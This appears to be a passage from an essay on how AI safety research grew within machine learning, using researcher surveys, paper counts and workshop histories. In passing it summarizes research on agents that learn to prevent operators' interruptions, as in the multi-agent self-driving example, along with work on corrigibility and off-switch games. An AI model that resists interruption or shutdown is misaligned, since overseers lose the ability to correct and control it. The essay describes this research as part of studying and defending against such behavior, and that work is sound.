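The first figure is the sum of two rounded answers. Grace and colleagues give 48% in their text, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 49%. Either way, nearly all of the increase came between 2016 and 2022. A separate survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), had already found 68% before ChatGPT was released. But it described AI safety as making systems more robust, trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and according to the paper, the difference from 2016 may come from the definitions. Fifteen percent of its respondents called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, and 3% "not familiar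 at all".

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the fullest figures at hand for the 2024 round. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and 51% put it at 10% or more. But when asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The article also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. A person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about deepfakes, but these findings suggest that much of the support for "AI safety research" is support for near-term work.

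Wording can also change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their date for all occupations being fully automated was 2098, although the two questions seem to ask nearly the same thing. The extinction estimates vary less with wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's method, four versions of the question in 2023 gave medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%.

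### What response bias could do

People who care about AI risk may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the survey to 12 minutes, paying respondents and leaving its subject out of the invitation. Compared with a random sample of people who had not replied, respondents averaged fewer citations (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Citations and seniority did not predict when a respondent expected human-level machines, but the paper doesn't report whether they predicted opinions on safety. The survey's supporters included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which also paid for several of the workshops. Their support is no reason to distrust the numbers, but a survey by someone with no stake in the result would be useful.

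Response bias would affect the trend only if it changed between rounds, and it may have grown, because the response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. Suppose that opinion had not moved, and that 470 of every 1,000 authors still wanted more priority for safety. At a 10% response rate, a result of 72% would require replies from 72 of those 470 authors and 28 of the other 530, which are response rates of about 15% and 5%. A difference that large is hard to believe if the invitation does not reveal the subject. Response bias and the switch from two venues to six could each account for several points of the increase, but together they probably don't account for all of it.

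The survey may also be biased in the opposite direction. According to the survey paper, the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. Some of those companies employ large safety teams.

### Papers and arguments, 2016–2017

In 2016 Krakovna listed six papers at NIPS and its workshops that were relevant to long-term safety. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" and the paper on robots that explore without getting stuck were in the main track. Her report for the Future of Life Institute a year later describes four main-track papers. NIPS published about 570 papers in 2016 and 680 in 2017, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), so the main-track safety papers' share rose from about 0.35% to 0.6%. Krakovna chose highlights, so the counts may be incomplete, and an increase from two papers to four could easily be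 chance.

The names on the papers are more informative. Two of the four papers in 2017 came from outside the founding group. In one of them, "Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning", Kareem Amin and colleagues studied how an agent can learn a person's safety requirements when these stay the same across tasks and each task adds its own reward, which the agent can see. Watching the person do one task leaves many explanations open, since someone who carries a tray slowly may care about the china or may just be tired. Watching them do other tasks rules some explanations out. The number of mistakes the agent makes before it learns the requirements is limited if it can choose the tasks, but not otherwise. Krakovna cautioned that an agent might choose tasks that people find hard to interpret.

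In the other paper, El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues extended Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions to groups of agents. Suppose one self-driving car follows another on a narrow road. Whenever an operator stops the car in front, the one behind has to stop too, so it may learn to prevent the first car's interruptions even if neither car has learned to resist its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore used a different definition from Orseau and Armstrong's, requiring that interruptions not change how the agents learn from each other. It does not require the agents to reach the best policy, which is difficult to guarantee for a group.

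Krakovna concluded that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She was well informed but not neutral, since she worked on safety at DeepMind and wrote for an institute that funded the subject. She also mentions that Pieter Abbeel ended his keynote by asking how to make sure that machines, which might one day be smarter than us, share our values. The keynote put this question to the whole conference, but Abbeel had coauthored "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", so it is weak evidence of interest outside the group.

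Skeptics did not soften their views in these years. In early 2017, in Issue 29 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark described a Stanford lecture in which Ng spoke of an "evil AI hype circle". Ng said that exaggerated fears bring in research money, and the research then produces more hype. He called the funding "a massive misallocation of resources" and thought it distracted people from job losses. Accounts of the 2015 symposium attribute nothing this harsh to him. LeCun had said in mid-2016 that he did not expect AI to become an existential threat, because people clever enough to build superhuman machines would probably not be stupid enough to give them unlimited power. Russell thought the arguments for ignoring the problem failed so plainly that they must come from defensiveness.

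Ng was objecting to the money and publicity for long-term safety, and neither side was describing conference papers. A field can consider a subject overfunded while its reviewers accept a few good papers on it. Ng's complaint shows, though, that long-term safety had become visible enough to annoy people. Clark, who worked at OpenAI, which did some of this research, suspected that people felt too strongly about the topic to look at the research, much of which seemed reasonable to him.

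### Publication counts since 2020

Counts of safety papers in later years run into the thousands, but they cover more than long-term safety. *Brainrot* (2026), which examines research related to generative AI at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, finds about 600 papers on AI safety in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from about 9% to about 12%, which implies a total of roughly 6,700 papers in 2022 and 16,700 in 2025. If the share had stayed at 9%, there would have been about 1,500 safety papers in 2025, so the growth of the conferences accounts for about 900 of the 1,400 additional safety papers.

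The same caution applies to any comparison with the workshop years. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the number of papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS rose from 1,206 in 2014, when IJCAI did not meet, to 12,026 in 2024. The number of papers on any subject that kept its share would therefore have grown about tenfold.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) examines the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025. It treats the machine learning and language conferences as where most refereed technical safety work appears, a sign of how far the subject had moved since 2015. AIES, FAccT and a smaller ethics conference supplied only 2.5% of the papers. That figure covers papers on every subject, so it reflects the small size of the ethics conferences and doesn't measure their share of safety research.

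*Mind the Gap!*, by Roytburg and Miller, studies the separation between safety and ethics by mapping who has written papers with whom, using twelve conferences: four on AI and machine learning, five on language, and three specialized ones (AIES, FAccT and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). It finds that researchers mostly collaborate within their own side, but this should be compared with what chance would produce. If 80% of the authors were on one side and everyone paired up at random, 68% of the pairs (0.8² + 0.2²) would still be within one side. Coauthorship also misses other kinds of influence. For example, it would not show that a researcher changed her mind after a talk in Barcelona if she then wrote a paper with her usual colleagues.

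The results of all these studies depend on how each one defines safety. A count based on titles and abstracts omits a paper that mentions safety only in its introduction, but includes one on offensive language that has nothing to do with losing control of a machine. *Whose Safety?* starts in 2020 and *Brainrot*'s comparison in 2022, so neither can date the change to the workshop years. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a literature review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, covers earlier years and finds that the number of safety papers has grown increasingly fast since 2016.

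### Three workshop papers and their successors

Another check is to follow particular workshop papers into the refereed literature and see who took them up.

| Workshop paper | First refereed successor | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| "Corrigibility", AAAI-15 | "Safely Interruptible Agents", UAI 2016 (shares an author) | El Mhamdi and colleagues, NIPS 2017; "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game", AAAI 2025 |
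| Taylor's paper on quantilizers, AAAI-16 | Everitt and colleagues, IJCAI-17 (no shared author) | Carey's experiments, ICLR workshop, 2019; "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers", 2022 |
| "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", AAAI-16 | Turner and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021 (no shared author) | Thorstad's critique |

All three ideas reached refereed proceedings, one of them after five years. Most of the people who took them there were close to the founding group. Armstrong coauthored the first two papers on shutdown. Krakovna, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, and Shane Legg, who had called in Montréal for this kind of research, coauthored the paper that used quantilizers. El Mhamdi and his colleagues in Lausanne are the clearest early case of outsiders building on the work. They started from the UAI version, with its textbook algorithms, rather than the 2015 paper.

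The table includes only successors explicitly about safety, so it cannot show how widely the ideas spread in AI as a whole. A better test would count citations by researchers who had never written on safety before and compare them with citations of other papers from the same workshops. Even those citations might not reflect the workshops' influence, because many readers would have found the papers online. For example, MIRI had announced "Corrigibility" on its own website three months before the workshop in Austin.

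### Did the workshops cause the change?

Safety research grew after the workshops, but several other things happened in the same years. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Workshops | Safety papers increase first at the conferences that hosted workshops and among the people who attended |
| Progress in deep learning | Papers increase everywhere, in step with the abilities or failures of new systems |
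| New funding | The increase comes mainly from teams with grants |
| Safety teams at AI companies | The most influential papers have authors at those companies |
| Public attention | Opinions change even among researchers in fields that had no workshops |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assume that deep learning is part of the reason for the growth. The surveys cast some doubt on the idea that researchers turned to safety because they began to expect human-level machines sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted safety given more priority rose by over 20 points, but the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task barely changed, from 2061 to 2059. In 2023, that forecast moved up to 2047, while the share rose by one point. Deep learning may still have contributed by bringing into use systems that visibly failed.

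OpenAI and DeepMind have the best claim to credit for the most influential result, learning from comparisons, and their researchers might have done the same work if no workshop had ever met. The evidence that workshops influenced the work is stronger for the Berkeley group. "The Off-Switch Game" appeared at a workshop before IJCAI published it, and Smitha Milli took a poster on a closely related question to Barcelona before the 2017 paper on obedient robots. But these researchers were already committed to the subject, so the workshops may have improved their papers or sped them up without bringing anyone new into the field.

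Comparing conferences is one way to isolate the workshops' effect. ICML and NIPS had workshops from 2016, whereas ICLR did not host Safe Machine Learning until 2019. If the share of papers on long-term safety rose between 2015 and 2018 from 0.2% to 0.8% at ICML and NIPS, and from 0.2% to 0.7% at ICLR, only about 0.1 percentage points of the increase could be attributed to the workshops. This would be an underestimate, because many of the same people publish at all three conferences and could have taken an idea from a workshop in Barcelona to ICLR. For funding, the natural comparison is between teams that narrowly won one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants and teams that narrowly missed one.

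Attendance lists would be even more useful. With them, someone could check whether people who attended the reliability workshops without having written on safety were more likely to do so in the next two years than coauthors who did not attend. But people choose which workshops to attend, and those curious about safety might have started writing about it anyway. Similarly, Steinhardt, Weller and the others proposed the workshops because some researchers were already interested, so part of the growth that followed would probably have happened without the workshops.
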